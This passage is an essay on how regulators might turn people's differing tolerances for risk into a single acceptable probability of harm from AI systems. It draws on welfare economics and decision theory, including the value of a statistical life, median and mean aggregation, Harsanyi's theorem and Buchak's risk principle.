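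However, the exchange rate depends on how much money people have. In a simple model, a person has wealth w and a probability p of dying, and u(w) is the satisfaction, or utility, they get from their wealth if they live. If money is worth nothing to them after death, their expected utility is (1 − p) × u(w). The compensation that exactly offsets a small extra risk, per unit of risk, is then:

value of a statistical life = u(w) ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w)]

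Here u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. It is larger for a poorer person, which makes the value of a statistical life smaller. The model also assumes that u(w) is lower for someone with less wealth, which reduces the value further. If utility is the square root of wealth, for instance, the value is proportional to wealth.

Suppose Eva and Finn have the same beliefs and the same utility function, but Eva has four times Finn's wealth. To take on a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, Eva would want $160 a year and Finn would want $40. If an employer offers each of them $100, Finn takes the job and Eva refuses, because $100 is worth more to Finn. An economist who saw only their decisions might wrongly conclude that Finn minds danger less.

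Poor people may also have fewer jobs to choose from. If the only employer in town pays $10 extra for the same risk, the workers' apparent value of a statistical life is just $1 million, although they might have demanded far more if they had other options. Pay also doesn't always rise with danger. Otway and Cohen noted that larger American coal mines generally paid higher wages than smaller ones, even though the smaller mines had higher accident rates.

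### One value for everyone, or several?

A regulator could use a separate value for each group or the same value for all. The argument for separate values is strongest when the people a rule protects also pay for it. Suppose a safety rule removes a 1-in-100,000 risk and adds $100 to the price of something Finn has to buy. At the standard value of $14.2 million, removing the risk is worth $142, so the rule passes. But Finn would have paid only $40 to remove the risk, so by his own valuation the rule leaves him $60 worse off.

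The argument reverses when somebody else profits from the risk. Suppose a company can build a hazardous plant in a district of 10,000 people like Eva or one of 10,000 people like Finn, and the plant would expose each resident to a 1-in-100,000 yearly risk of death. With separate values, the risk counts as a cost of $1.6 million a year in Eva's district and $400,000 in Finn's, so a regulator who minimised total cost would always choose Finn's, the poorer district. Third parties to an AI system are in the same position as these residents. If a developer used separate values for a model available worldwide, it would count a death in a poor country as a smaller loss than a death in a rich one. A single value seems easier to defend for third parties, though the standard would then follow each person's own choices less closely.

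US practice mostly follows the single-value approach. The Department of Homeland Security uses the transport department's figure, which was $12.5 million in 2022 dollars (Houser and Sunstein 2024, *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*). The transport department raises its figure for inflation and for growth in real incomes. It therefore expects people to pay more for safety as the country gets richer, but it doesn't publish separate values for rich and poor people.

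The Consumer Product Safety Commission, another US agency, issued guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, and its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a comment by Viscusi that the approach had "no sound rationale". Young children don't earn wages, so any value for them has to come from what adults would pay on their behalf. Even a well-designed study of behaviour would therefore measure the parents' tolerance for a risk to the child rather than the child's own tolerance.

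### What do a billion AI users accept?

More than a billion people use AI systems, which suggests that many find AI useful enough to outweigh the drawbacks and dangers they see for themselves. A company could argue that this choice counts for more than polls in which most Americans want AI to slow down. But using AI doesn't show approval of how companies develop it. Even the heavy users in the Annenberg survey were more often negative about AI than positive.

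Users also can't accept a trade-off they don't know about. OpenAI published no probability of harm for GPT-6.1 Astra that customers could have weighed against the model's benefits. If a later model also comes without such a figure, people's use of it may show that they trust the company to have kept the risk low. It would then be circular for the company to cite that use as a reason to allow more risk.

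Mass use of AI is weakest as evidence that people accept a risk of catastrophe, because one person who quits barely changes that risk. Suppose AI has a billion users and a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that this chance is proportional to the number of users. Someone who quits lowers the chance by one in a trillion. At $14.2 million per statistical life, that reduction in their own risk is worth about a thousandth of a cent, so they will keep using AI if it is worth $500 a year to them.

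Yet if everyone quit, the 0.1% risk would disappear, and at the same rate each user would gain $14,200 worth of safety and lose a $500 product. All billion users could therefore keep using AI while wishing that nobody did. By the earlier formula, each would accept a yearly risk of about 0.0035%. The risk in this example is 28 times higher, but the number of users would not show that it exceeds what they accept.

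Usage figures leave out people who don't use AI, although some of the risk falls on them. For example, a landlord's subscription to an AI email agent would be counted the same way even if the tenant objected.

### When behaviour is good evidence

These examples suggest that a choice reveals risk tolerance only if the chooser understands the risk, has a reasonable alternative, and is the only person exposed. Few AI deployments meet all three conditions.

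| Deployment | Do the people exposed know the risk? | Can they avoid it at reasonable cost? | Does the risk fall only on the chooser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist asks a chatbot for help with a crossword | Yes, roughly | Yes | Yes |
| An adult asks a chatbot about a mild symptom | Partly | Yes, if they can afford a doctor | Mostly |
| An employer requires staff to use an AI assistant | Partly | Only by changing jobs | No, customers are exposed too |
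| A landlord runs an agent on a full inbox | Tenants may not know it exists | Only by moving out | No |
| A company releases a model that could help attackers disable a power grid | No | No | No |

Behaviour is most informative in the top rows, where a threshold matters least because the stakes are low or the user can decide alone. It provides almost no evidence about the power grid, where a public limit is most important. Other industries already make some allowance for people who can't easily get away from a hazard. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. They also list the consent of the people affected as a criterion separate from any threshold, and a prisoner doesn't give that consent by staying near a gas plant.

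For the cases in between, companies could offer choices that give better evidence of risk tolerance. Suppose the developer of the email agent publishes its 0.3% yearly chance of a serious leak and offers a more restricted version, with a 0.1% chance, for $20 a year more. A user who understands both figures and declines values the reduction of 0.2 percentage points at less than $20, which puts the cost of a leak to them below $10,000. That would be much stronger evidence of users' tolerance than the number of subscriptions. A landlord could similarly offer lower rent to tenants who let the agent read their messages, with no penalty for refusing. Their answers would be some evidence of the tenants' own tolerance, although poorer tenants would probably agree to a smaller discount.

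## What happens if the median or the average person sets the limit?

Even if researchers solved the problems with surveys and behavioural data and knew everyone's risk tolerance exactly, a regulator would still have to turn those tolerances into one limit. When people's tolerances differ by factors of thousands, choosing the median instead of the average can also change the limit by a factor of thousands.

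### Five groups and one limit

Suppose an AI system runs chemical plants across a country, where an accident would kill 1,000 people. Nobody disputes the risk estimate. The population consists of five equal groups. In return for the system's benefits, the groups would accept a yearly accident risk of up to 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million), 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million), 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000), 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) and 10⁻² (1 in 100), respectively.

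| Rule | Limit on the yearly chance | One accident every | Share of people who accept this risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | about 2 × 10⁻³ | 500 years | 20% |
| Median | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 60% |
| Geometric mean | about 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 160,000 years | 60% |
| Level that four groups in five accept | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million years | 80% |
| Minimum | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 100% |

The arithmetic mean is about 200 times the median, and 99% of it comes from the most risk-tolerant group. If the other four groups all became ten times more cautious, the mean would barely change.

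The geometric mean averages the exponents instead: (−8 − 7 − 5 − 4 − 2) ÷ 5 = −5.2, and 10⁻⁵·² is about 6 × 10⁻⁶. It seems a natural average for numbers that differ by powers of ten, but if anyone's tolerance is zero, the product of all the tolerances is zero, and so is the limit. Some of the Australians who refused a 1% risk of catastrophe may well have refused any risk at all, so a regulator who used the geometric mean might be giving each of them a veto.

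The median in the table counts every person equally, although some people live much closer to a plant than others. A regulator could weight people by exposure, for instance by each group's expected deaths in an accident. Suppose the five groups, from the most cautious to the boldest, would suffer 350, 250, 200, 100 and 100 of the 1,000 deaths. The two most cautious groups then hold 60% of the weight, and the median falls to 10⁻⁷. If the order were reversed, with 350 deaths in the boldest group, the weighted median would be 10⁻⁴, a thousand times higher, even with everyone's tolerance unchanged.

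### The case for the median

The main argument for the median is that it can beat any other limit in a majority vote. The three most cautious groups would vote for the median limit of 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻⁴, and the three boldest would vote for it over 10⁻⁷. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this holds whenever preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

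Preferences over risk limits should often have this shape. If every system offers the same benefit, a group's favourite limit is its own risk tolerance, because a higher limit admits systems it would reject and a lower one blocks systems it would accept.

But people may also care about a limit's side effects. Suppose three equal groups must choose between a strict, a medium and a lax limit. The first ranks them strict, medium, lax, and the second ranks them medium, lax, strict. The third prefers the lax limit but thinks a medium one would cost nearly as much as a strict one and save few lives, so it ranks them lax, strict, medium. The strict limit then beats the medium one, the medium beats the lax, and the lax beats the strict, each by two groups to one, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can decide the result.

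The median is also hard to manipulate. Under the arithmetic mean, the boldest group could claim to accept a 5% chance instead of 1%, which would raise the mean to about 1%, the limit that group wants. The same exaggeration wouldn't change the median. The median is easier to measure too, because survey researchers need to know only that two groups fall below 10⁻⁵ and two above it. They don't need to know whether the most cautious respondents mean 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹², a distinction few people could make reliably.

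With an odd number of people, the median is always a tolerance that somebody holds, but the mean may not be. In *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, Nguyen (2026) shows why this can matter in a related setting, where people judge a gamble by one percentile of its outcomes. A cautious person might look at the 10th percentile, which only the worst tenth of outcomes fall below, and another might look at the 50th. A committee that judges gambles by one percentile can be sure of respecting unanimous preferences only if some member uses that percentile.

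Suppose one committee member judges projects by their 10th-percentile payoff, the other by their 50th, and the committee uses the average, the 30th. Project A pays $0 in the worst 20% of cases and $10 otherwise. Project B pays $1 in the worst 40% and $11 otherwise. Both members prefer B, which pays $1 instead of $0 at the 10th percentile and $11 instead of $10 at the 50th. But at the 30th, A pays $10 and B pays $1, so the committee chooses A against both members' wishes. Nguyen calls such a percentile a "phantom level".

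This is only an analogy, since a percentile is not a tolerated probability of harm. Nguyen also finds that when people only compare a gamble with a sure outcome, the representative level need only lie between the lowest and highest levels in the group. Approving or rejecting a single AI system looks more like that case. All five groups would accept a 10⁻⁹ risk and reject a 10% risk, and any limit from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² agrees with them on both. Unanimity therefore doesn't rule out the mean or any other limit in that range.

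### What the median leaves out

The median depends on how many people would accept a risk, but not on how strongly they feel about it. Suppose everyone is equally wealthy, and a regulator proposes to raise the limit from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. People in the two most cautious groups would each pay $500 a year to stop the change, and everyone else would pay $10 a year to bring it about. For every five people, opponents would pay a total of $1,000 a year and supporters $30, but the change would still pass under the median standard because three of the five support it.

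The median also doesn't account for who benefits. In the email agent example, it protected third parties only because they outnumbered the users. If they had been the minority, the users could have imposed the risk on them, as the three bolder groups can here. Weighting the median by exposure helps only if the people who gain least also face the most danger.

A median can also change abruptly. If slightly more than 10% of the population moved from the middle group to the 10⁻⁷ group, the limit would become a hundred times stricter. If tolerances shift as easily as Democrats' views on the pace of AI did in 2026, a limit tied to the current median would be unstable. A regulator could average the median over several years, but the limit would then respond more slowly to real changes in tolerance.

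### Harsanyi's theorem

A planner who wants to count how much people gain and lose can look to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities and that each person, like the planner, chooses the option with the highest expected utility. It also assumes that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

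u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + constant

Here u₀ is the planner's utility, u₁ to uₙ are those of the n individuals, and a₁ to aₙ are the weights.

To apply this to the five groups, let bᵢ be the utility that group i gains from the AI system and Lᵢ the utility it would lose in an accident. The group accepts a probability of up to bᵢ ÷ Lᵢ, which is its tolerance. A planner who gives every group the same weight accepts the system up to:

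limit = (sum of the gains bᵢ) ÷ (sum of the losses Lᵢ)

The tolerances alone don't determine this limit, because they give only the ratio of each group's gain to its loss. If an accident would be equally bad for every group, the differences in tolerance must come from the gains, and the limit is the arithmetic mean, about 2 × 10⁻³. If every group gains equally from the system, the differences must come from the losses, and the limit is the harmonic mean:

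5 ÷ (10⁸ + 10⁷ + 10⁵ + 10⁴ + 10²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁸

The first limit is about 45,000 times the second, although both come from the same theorem, weights and tolerances. Neither assumption is very plausible. The first means that the boldest group gains a million times as much from the system as the most cautious group, and the second means that the most cautious group would lose a million times as much in an accident as the boldest. Still, the calculation shows what anyone defending the arithmetic mean must believe about the benefits.

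If the median person sets the limit, it stays the same even if the most risk-tolerant group becomes ten times more tolerant. No fixed set of weights spread over several groups can reproduce this, because with such weights the limit rises whenever any of those groups gains more from the system.

Smith (2004) notes in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* that many have argued that a weighted sum fails to capture equity. If an accident is going to kill 1,000 people and every death counts the same, the sum is equal whether the victims are certain to come from one town or a fair lottery picks them from the whole country, but many people would think the lottery fairer.

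### When people disagree about the probabilities too

Harsanyi's planner works with probabilities that everyone accepts, but estimates of AI risk range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that a group generally can't solve this problem by combining its members' beliefs into one estimate, combining their values separately, and then choosing the best option. They required that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, that it adopt any belief all its members share, and that it never choose an option when everyone would prefer another. The only way to combine beliefs that always meets these conditions is to copy one fixed member's beliefs, whatever the others think.

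For example, an AI system might dispatch ambulances for a city and the surrounding countryside. One kind of failure would delay ambulances in the city, and another would delay them in the countryside. Each population gains 1 unit of utility from the system and loses 10 if the failure hits its own area. City residents put the chance of the city failure at 5% and of the rural failure at 25%. Rural residents think the reverse. Each population expects 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, so both want the system.

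A regulator that averages the two populations' beliefs puts the probability of each failure at 15%, so each population's expected result is 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5. Because both results are negative, the total is negative for any positive weights on the two populations, and the regulator must reject a system that everybody wants. To approve it, the regulator has to move towards one side's beliefs. If it adopts the city's beliefs, it must also give city residents more than three times the weight of rural residents.

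Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that it need not be wrong to overrule a preference everyone shares. The Pareto principle requires society to follow any such preference. Mongin objects that people can share a preference for conflicting reasons, which he calls "spurious unanimity". The city residents want the system because they expect it to fail in the countryside, and the rural residents want it because they expect it to fail in the city. At least one group must be badly wrong about the probabilities. Because their reasons conflict, their agreement gives the regulator no common reason to approve the system.

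*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the same problem with a duel. Each of two gentlemen assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel, and −5 to dying. Each is at least 85% sure he will win, so both prefer to fight. But whoever wins, their average value is −2. Similarly, two countries might both oppose a joint limit on military AI because each is sure its own systems would win, and their agreement would be poor evidence that the limit was unnecessary.

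The solution that Gilboa and colleagues propose is to apply the unanimity condition only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Society must be indifferent between two such options when all its members are. This is enough to bring back Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities, and it also makes society's probability a weighted sum of individual probabilities:

p₀ = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ, where the weights v add up to 1

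The condition doesn't by itself prevent one person from getting all the weight, but further conditions can. It lets a regulator first settle on an estimate of the risk and then ask how much of that risk people would tolerate. A regulator who works this way will sometimes reject a system that everyone would have voted for. That seems acceptable in the ambulance case, though a regulator who did it often would probably struggle to keep public support.

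### Why a group can share money but not deaths

Robert Wilson's "The Theory of Syndicates" (1968) is more permissive about how much risk a group should take. Wilson studied people who make a decision together and divide the payoff, such as investors in an oil well. According to *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025), he mainly asked when such a group's choices look like those of a single person with one utility function and one set of beliefs.

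In this literature, "risk tolerance" means an amount of money, so this section calls it monetary tolerance. Smith explains it as roughly the amount r at which a person is indifferent between refusing and taking a coin toss that wins r or loses half of r. Wilson showed that a group that agrees on the probabilities and divides a risk efficiently should act like one person whose monetary tolerance is the sum of its members'. In *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty*, Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues (1986) derive the same sum as an approximation for a wide class of preferences.

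The reason lies in how the cost of a risk grows. For a small gamble, the amount that a person would pay to avoid the uncertainty is approximately:

cost of risk = variance of the payoff ÷ (2 × monetary tolerance)

Someone who takes half of a gamble faces a quarter of its variance, so dividing a risk reduces its total cost. The total cost is lowest when each person's share is proportional to their monetary risk tolerance. It then equals the variance of the whole gamble divided by twice the sum of the tolerances.

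Smith gives an example of three shareholders with risk tolerances of $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million, which add up to $8.33 million. Together they could just about accept a coin toss that wins $8.33 million or loses $4.17 million, though none of them would take it alone. The first shareholder would take a 24% share, and so stand to win $2 million or lose $1 million.

The three also disagree much less once they hold efficient shares. With equal shares, they value a coin toss for $5 million or nothing at $1.994 million, $2.202 million and $2.184 million. After trading shares, they all value it at about $2.15 million.

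The same rule gives an absurd answer when applied to the five groups. Their tolerances for the accident add up to 1.01%, which is more than even the most risk-tolerant group would accept. Adding up individuals' tolerances is worse, because the sum exceeds 100% with only 500 people in these proportions.

The rule fails because a death can't be divided among people. US regulators would value 1,000 deaths at $14.2 billion, and a financial loss of that size comes to $142 each if 100 million people share it. But if an accident kills 1,000 people, each victim loses their whole life, and the survivors can't take on part of that loss. People can share the chance of being a victim, but sharing it doesn't change the number of deaths.

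This also limits a well-known argument for letting governments ignore risk. Gallagher and Snow's *Evaluating uncertain public projects* describes the Arrow–Lind theorem, under which the social cost of a public project's risk becomes negligible in a large economy, so a government should judge the project by its expected value alone. In the formula above, n people with equal monetary tolerances have n times the tolerance of one, and the cost of risk shrinks towards zero as n grows. But according to *A Note on the Arrow Lind Theorem*, the theorem also requires each person's share of the net returns to shrink towards zero. A government can meet that condition when an AI system crashes the payment network, by spreading the financial loss across the population, but it cannot spread the deaths from an AI accident in the same way.

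Efficient risk-sharing also lets cautious people take on less risk. In *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Gollier (2003) calls the ability to share risks efficiently the "crucial assumption" of his model. People with more monetary risk tolerance carry more of the risk in this model, and their beliefs count for more in the group's decision. Someone with no tolerance carries no risk, so the group can reasonably ignore their beliefs. But people who live near an AI-run chemical plant can't pass their exposure to somebody bolder, so Gollier's reason for giving the most cautious people no weight doesn't apply to them.

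Smith finds that, when shares are fixed, a group that respects unanimous preferences must have a risk tolerance between the lowest and highest that its members want the group to have. For the five groups, the equivalent is the range that unanimity already allowed, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻².

His calculations also suggest why a company's owners might want to take more risk than the public does. A shareholder with a monetary tolerance of $100,000 and $10,000 of stock in a $10 billion company owns a millionth of it, so would want the company to act as if its monetary tolerance were $100 billion. An AI developer with such owners would be close to neutral about financial risk. The owners can hold shares in many other companies, but the people its systems endanger can't spread the risk to their lives in the same way.

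### A planner who chooses for everyone

Since the harm can't be shared out, someone has to choose a single level of risk for people with different attitudes to risk. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (Balter and Schweizer, 2021) studies a planner who must make such a choice. Its main example is a pension fund, but it also mentions national defence and public transport safety standards, where everyone faces the same threat.

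They avoid adding up individual utilities, which have no common scale. That was the difficulty with Harsanyi's theorem, where different assumptions about scale moved the limit by a factor of 45,000. Instead, the planner works out each person's certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money that the person considers as good as the gamble. The planner then chooses the option that maximises:

average of v(certainty equivalent)

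The function v expresses how much the planner dislikes inequality between people. If v is a straight line, only the average certainty equivalent matters. The more sharply v curves, the more weight the rule gives to whoever is worst off. In the limit, the most risk-averse person sets the threshold, so the most-averse standard is an extreme case of this rule.

Suppose a fund must invest the same share of everyone's savings in stocks, which return 4 percentage points a year more than a safe account, with a volatility of 20%. In the model, someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of γ would ideally invest 1 ÷ γ of their savings. Three savers have coefficients of 1, 2 and 9, so they want 100%, 50% and 11%. If v is a logarithm, the planner invests what a person with the average coefficient of 4 would want, which is 25%.

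That is half of what the median saver wants, and less than half of the average of the three preferred shares, 54%. The planner goes below the median because too much risk hurts the cautious saver more than too little hurts the others. With 50% in stocks, the cautious saver would be no better off than in a safe account that paid 2.5 percentage points less interest. The planner takes into account how strongly each saver is affected, which the median ignores, but doesn't give the cautious saver a veto.

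The method would be harder to use for AI accidents because the planner would have to express a risk of death in money, and the answers would depend on wealth, as they did for Eva and Finn. Balter and Schweizer also show how a planner can offer a small menu of options so that people sort themselves by risk attitude. An AI company can offer such a menu to its users, but not to third parties.

*Welfare Analysis with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences* (Eden 2020) addresses a related problem. Economists often measure how bad inequality is by asking what people would pay to avoid a lottery over everyone's positions in society, but when people's attitudes to risk differ, it isn't clear whose attitude to use. Eden proposes asking the question repeatedly.

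Suppose one person has $100 and another has nothing, and each imagines an equal chance of being either. If the first is neutral about risk and the second has a utility equal to the square root of money, the first values this lottery at $50 and the second at $25. They then consider an equal chance of $50 or $25, which the first values at $37.50 and the second at about $36.40. After another round, both values are about $37. The method combines the two attitudes to risk without adopting either one, but it needs complete and precise answers from both people.

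### Results from 2025 and 2026

People often can't give precise answers about AI, so recent theorems use a set of probabilities or utility functions for each person instead of a single one.

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues showed in 2016 that when each person considers a range of probabilities plausible, a planner can follow every unanimous preference and still give everyone some weight, as long as at least one probability lies in everybody's range. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that when people find some probabilities more plausible than others, the planner can do this only if everyone shares a probability they consider most plausible. Suppose two experts both accept anything from 1% to 5% as a plausible chance of an AI accident, but one thinks 2% most plausible and the other 3%. A planner who follows every unanimous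 preference must then ignore one of the experts.

The theorem uses a function cᵢ(p) that is zero for the probabilities person i finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. Under the Pareto principle, with aᵢ as the weight on person i's utility, the planner's own function c₀ must satisfy:

c₀(p) ≥ aᵢ × cᵢ(p), for every person i and every probability p

The planner must find some probability most plausible, so c₀ is zero there. For anyone with a positive weight, cᵢ must be zero at that same probability. If no probability makes everyone's cᵢ zero, at least one person must have zero weight. The result assumes that each person cares about some outcome that leaves the others indifferent.

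Kurata and Nakamura (2025) show in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that indecision can also create spurious agreement. They propose that if nobody considers one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. In their example, a reform would give one politician 30 units of utility in the first of two possible situations and −70 in the second, and the reverse to another politician. The status quo gives both zero. Both think the first situation's probability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, so each thinks the reform could be worthwhile, and neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. Under the proposed rule, society shouldn't say so either, even though the reform's average value across the two politicians is −20 in both situations.

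A planner who gave them equal weight would keep the status quo, which violates the proposed principle. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the principle usually forces the planner to consider only one person's values, even when everyone has the same range of beliefs. This problem goes away if society applies the principle only where people's values don't conflict.

The same principle does not lead to a dictatorship when everyone accepts the same probabilities and is unsure only about their own values. For that case, Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, derive an extension of Harsanyi's theorem. Each person has a set of possible utility functions. For every way of picking one function per person, the planner must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of those picked.

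For a risk limit, this could produce a range instead of a single number. Suppose one person's tolerance for an AI accident is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, and another's is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. If the planner gives them equal weight and an accident would be equally bad for both, the lowest combined limit is the mean of the two lower figures, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the highest is the mean of the two upper figures, about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. The planner would approve systems whose risk is below this range, reject those whose risk is above it, and wait to decide on the rest until the two people had made up their minds or the developer had reduced the risk.

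## Should the most risk-averse people set the limit?

In the five-group example, the median standard let three groups impose a risk that the other two rejected. The most-averse standard would prevent this, but in its crudest form it gives everyone a veto. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a more careful version, which bases the limit on the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could have and applies only when the decision-maker doesn't know the attitudes of the people affected.

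### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's argument in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) starts from the claim that two rational people can share the same beliefs and values and still choose differently. One example is a choice between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer is worth 1 unit of utility, success as a musician is worth 10, and failure at either is worth nothing. The chance of success is 99% in law and 10% in music. The expected utility is 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so someone who maximises expected utility would choose music. But people have only one life, and some would rather be nearly certain of a fairly good career than have a small chance of a much better one.

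To allow for this, Buchak adds a risk function, r. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the risk-weighted expected utility is:

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The worse outcome counts in full because the person is sure to do at least that well. The function r determines how much the chance of doing better adds. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 10% chance of success counts as only 1%. Music school is then worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and law school 0.99² × 1 ≈ 0.98, so this person chooses law school. They would choose law school even if success in music were worth 90.

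Economists often explain caution by saying that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Buchak instead explains it by risk attitude. The cautious student and the bold one agree on how good each career would be and differ only in their attitude to risk. Buchak thinks no argument could show that one attitude is correct. People want to avoid very bad outcomes and also to have a chance of very good ones, and each person must decide how to balance the two. Some balances are still unreasonable. If the chance of success in music were 98%, choosing law would be too cautious, and if it were 0.1%, choosing music would be reckless.

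Differences in people's attitudes to risk matter most in one-off choices with very bad possible outcomes. People may disagree about whether to take $4 or toss a coin for $10. If they could repeat the choice thousands of times, nearly all would toss the coin, because they would be almost certain to average about $5 per toss. People with different attitudes might therefore agree about an AI system that makes many small, independent errors, but disagree about one that could cause a single disaster.

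### Buchak's default principle

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposed a rule for making risky choices on another person's behalf, which she calls the Risk Principle. The decision-maker should use that person's own risk attitude if it is known, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. The person then can't reasonably complain that the choice was too risky, because the decision-maker gave the dangers either the weight that person would have given them or the most weight any reasonable person would.

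In her climate paper, Buchak applies the principle to future people, whom nobody can ask about their attitudes to risk. In a simplified example, unrestricted emissions give each future person a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of a benefit worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but removes the benefit. The expected utilities are −25 without limits and −100 with them, so a risk-neutral person would choose unrestricted emissions. With r(p) = p²·⁵, which is close to Buchak's guess at the most cautious reasonable attitude, the values are about −764 without limits and −248 with them, so limiting emissions is clearly better.

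Present people lose less in a disaster (−1,000 each) and would prefer unrestricted emissions. If they are risk-neutral, each is better off without limits by 435 units, while each future person is better off with limits by about 516. If the two groups are the same size and count equally, limits are better overall. Buchak can reach this result without giving future people a veto. She sees some merit in requiring everyone's agreement before taking a risk, but also in the view that this would ignore less cautious people entirely.

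A decision-maker could instead assume that a stranger has a typical attitude to risk. Buchak replies that if information about a group really is good evidence of what its members would choose, her principle already allows the decision-maker to use it. This matters for AI because most of the people exposed are alive and could answer a survey. In the email agent example, a developer who had good evidence of the tenants' attitudes would have to apply those attitudes, whether they were cautious or bold. The strict default would still apply to future people and to anyone the developer hadn't asked. Because companies would need evidence to justify a laxer limit, they would have a reason to find out what third parties think.

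### How cautious is the most cautious reasonable person?

Buchak tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could give the worse half of possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, but not much more. She excludes the maximin rule, which ranks options only by their worst outcome, because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well.

This version of the most-averse standard could be much less strict than a veto. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI system would bring 1 unit of benefit and that an accident would do 100,000 units of harm. A risk-neutral person would accept an accident probability of up to 1 in 100,000. With r(p) = p²·⁵, a small probability of disaster counts for about 2.5 times as much, so the most cautious reasonable person would accept up to 1 in 250,000. In the five-group example, the most cautious group's tolerance was one-thousandth of the median.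 If p²·⁵ is the limit of reasonable caution, a gap that large must come mostly from different views of the benefit and the harm, since the groups agreed on the probability.

However, a rule about the worse half of outcomes does little to limit the weight a person gives to very rare ones. A person could give the worse half five times the weight of the better half, as Buchak allows, and still give half of all the weight to the worst 1%. For that person, a small chance of disaster could count for 50 times its probability, which would reduce the acceptable chance to 1 in 5 million. Buchak leaves open exactly which attitudes are reasonable, so a regulator applying Buchak's principle to AI catastrophes would need a separate limit on how much weight a reasonable person can give to events this unlikely.

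### Do we have to follow other people's risk attitudes?

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), by philosopher Johanna Thoma, questions the step from a person's own choices to choices others make for them. In its main example, a patient can lose two years of life for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble's average loss is 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient would take it, but a cautious patient might reasonably choose the certain loss. A doctor choosing for the patient could use any reasonable attitude to risk, use one attitude for all patients, or defer to the patient's own. Buchak's principle requires the doctor to defer to the patient's attitude if it is known, and otherwise to use a single cautious one.

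According to Thoma, whether a doctor must defer to a patient's risk attitude depends on what a risk attitude is. Suppose the doctor takes the gamble for a cautious patient, and the patient loses no years of life. If the patient cared only about years of life, they got everything they wanted, though by a means they would not have chosen. But if they also valued not being exposed to a large loss, the doctor took that from them even though the gamble succeeded.

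Buchak holds that risk attitudes concern only how people pursue their goals. Thoma compares such an attitude to a habit of always taking the left of two identical heads of lettuce, which nobody else has a duty to follow. A risk attitude may matter more than that, perhaps because it is part of someone's character. Even so, a cautious person might be happy to have someone bolder act for them. The case for deferring to someone's risk attitude is also stronger when a relative makes a decision the patient would normally make than when an official sets a policy. Releasing an AI is more like setting a policy, since no tenant could have made that decision alone. The tenants' attitudes may still deserve respect, because many people think a government should stay neutral between its citizens' values.

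Buchak's default is also lopsided. Someone harmed by a risky choice can complain that it was too risky, but someone who missed out because of a cautious choice apparently can't complain that it was too safe. Buchak defends this with the example of a carpool driver who finds that the rear seat belts don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive without working belts, but doesn't need it to repair the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk. She admits she doesn't know why the two cases differ.

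The argument for letting the most risk-averse people set the limit is more convincing when caution means a half-hour delay than when it means someone goes without a treatment. Thoma cites an argument by Hecht that a decision-maker may take risks for people in a bad position if the gamble could give them a minimally decent life. A patient with no access to a doctor might reasonably complain if a regulator withheld an AI medical adviser because a well-insured patient would find it too risky.

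### From one person to a whole population

The Risk Principle covers decisions made for one person, but an AI release affects many. A regulator could add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then apply a risk function to the totals. Or it could work out how good the gamble is for each person, given that person's attitude to risk, and then add up the results. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) shows that these two methods can lead to opposite decisions.

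In his example, two people each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function r(p) = p², so each values the toss at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75.

| Order of calculation | Leave things as they are | Toss the coin | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up welfare first, then apply the risk function | 10 | 11 | Toss the coin |
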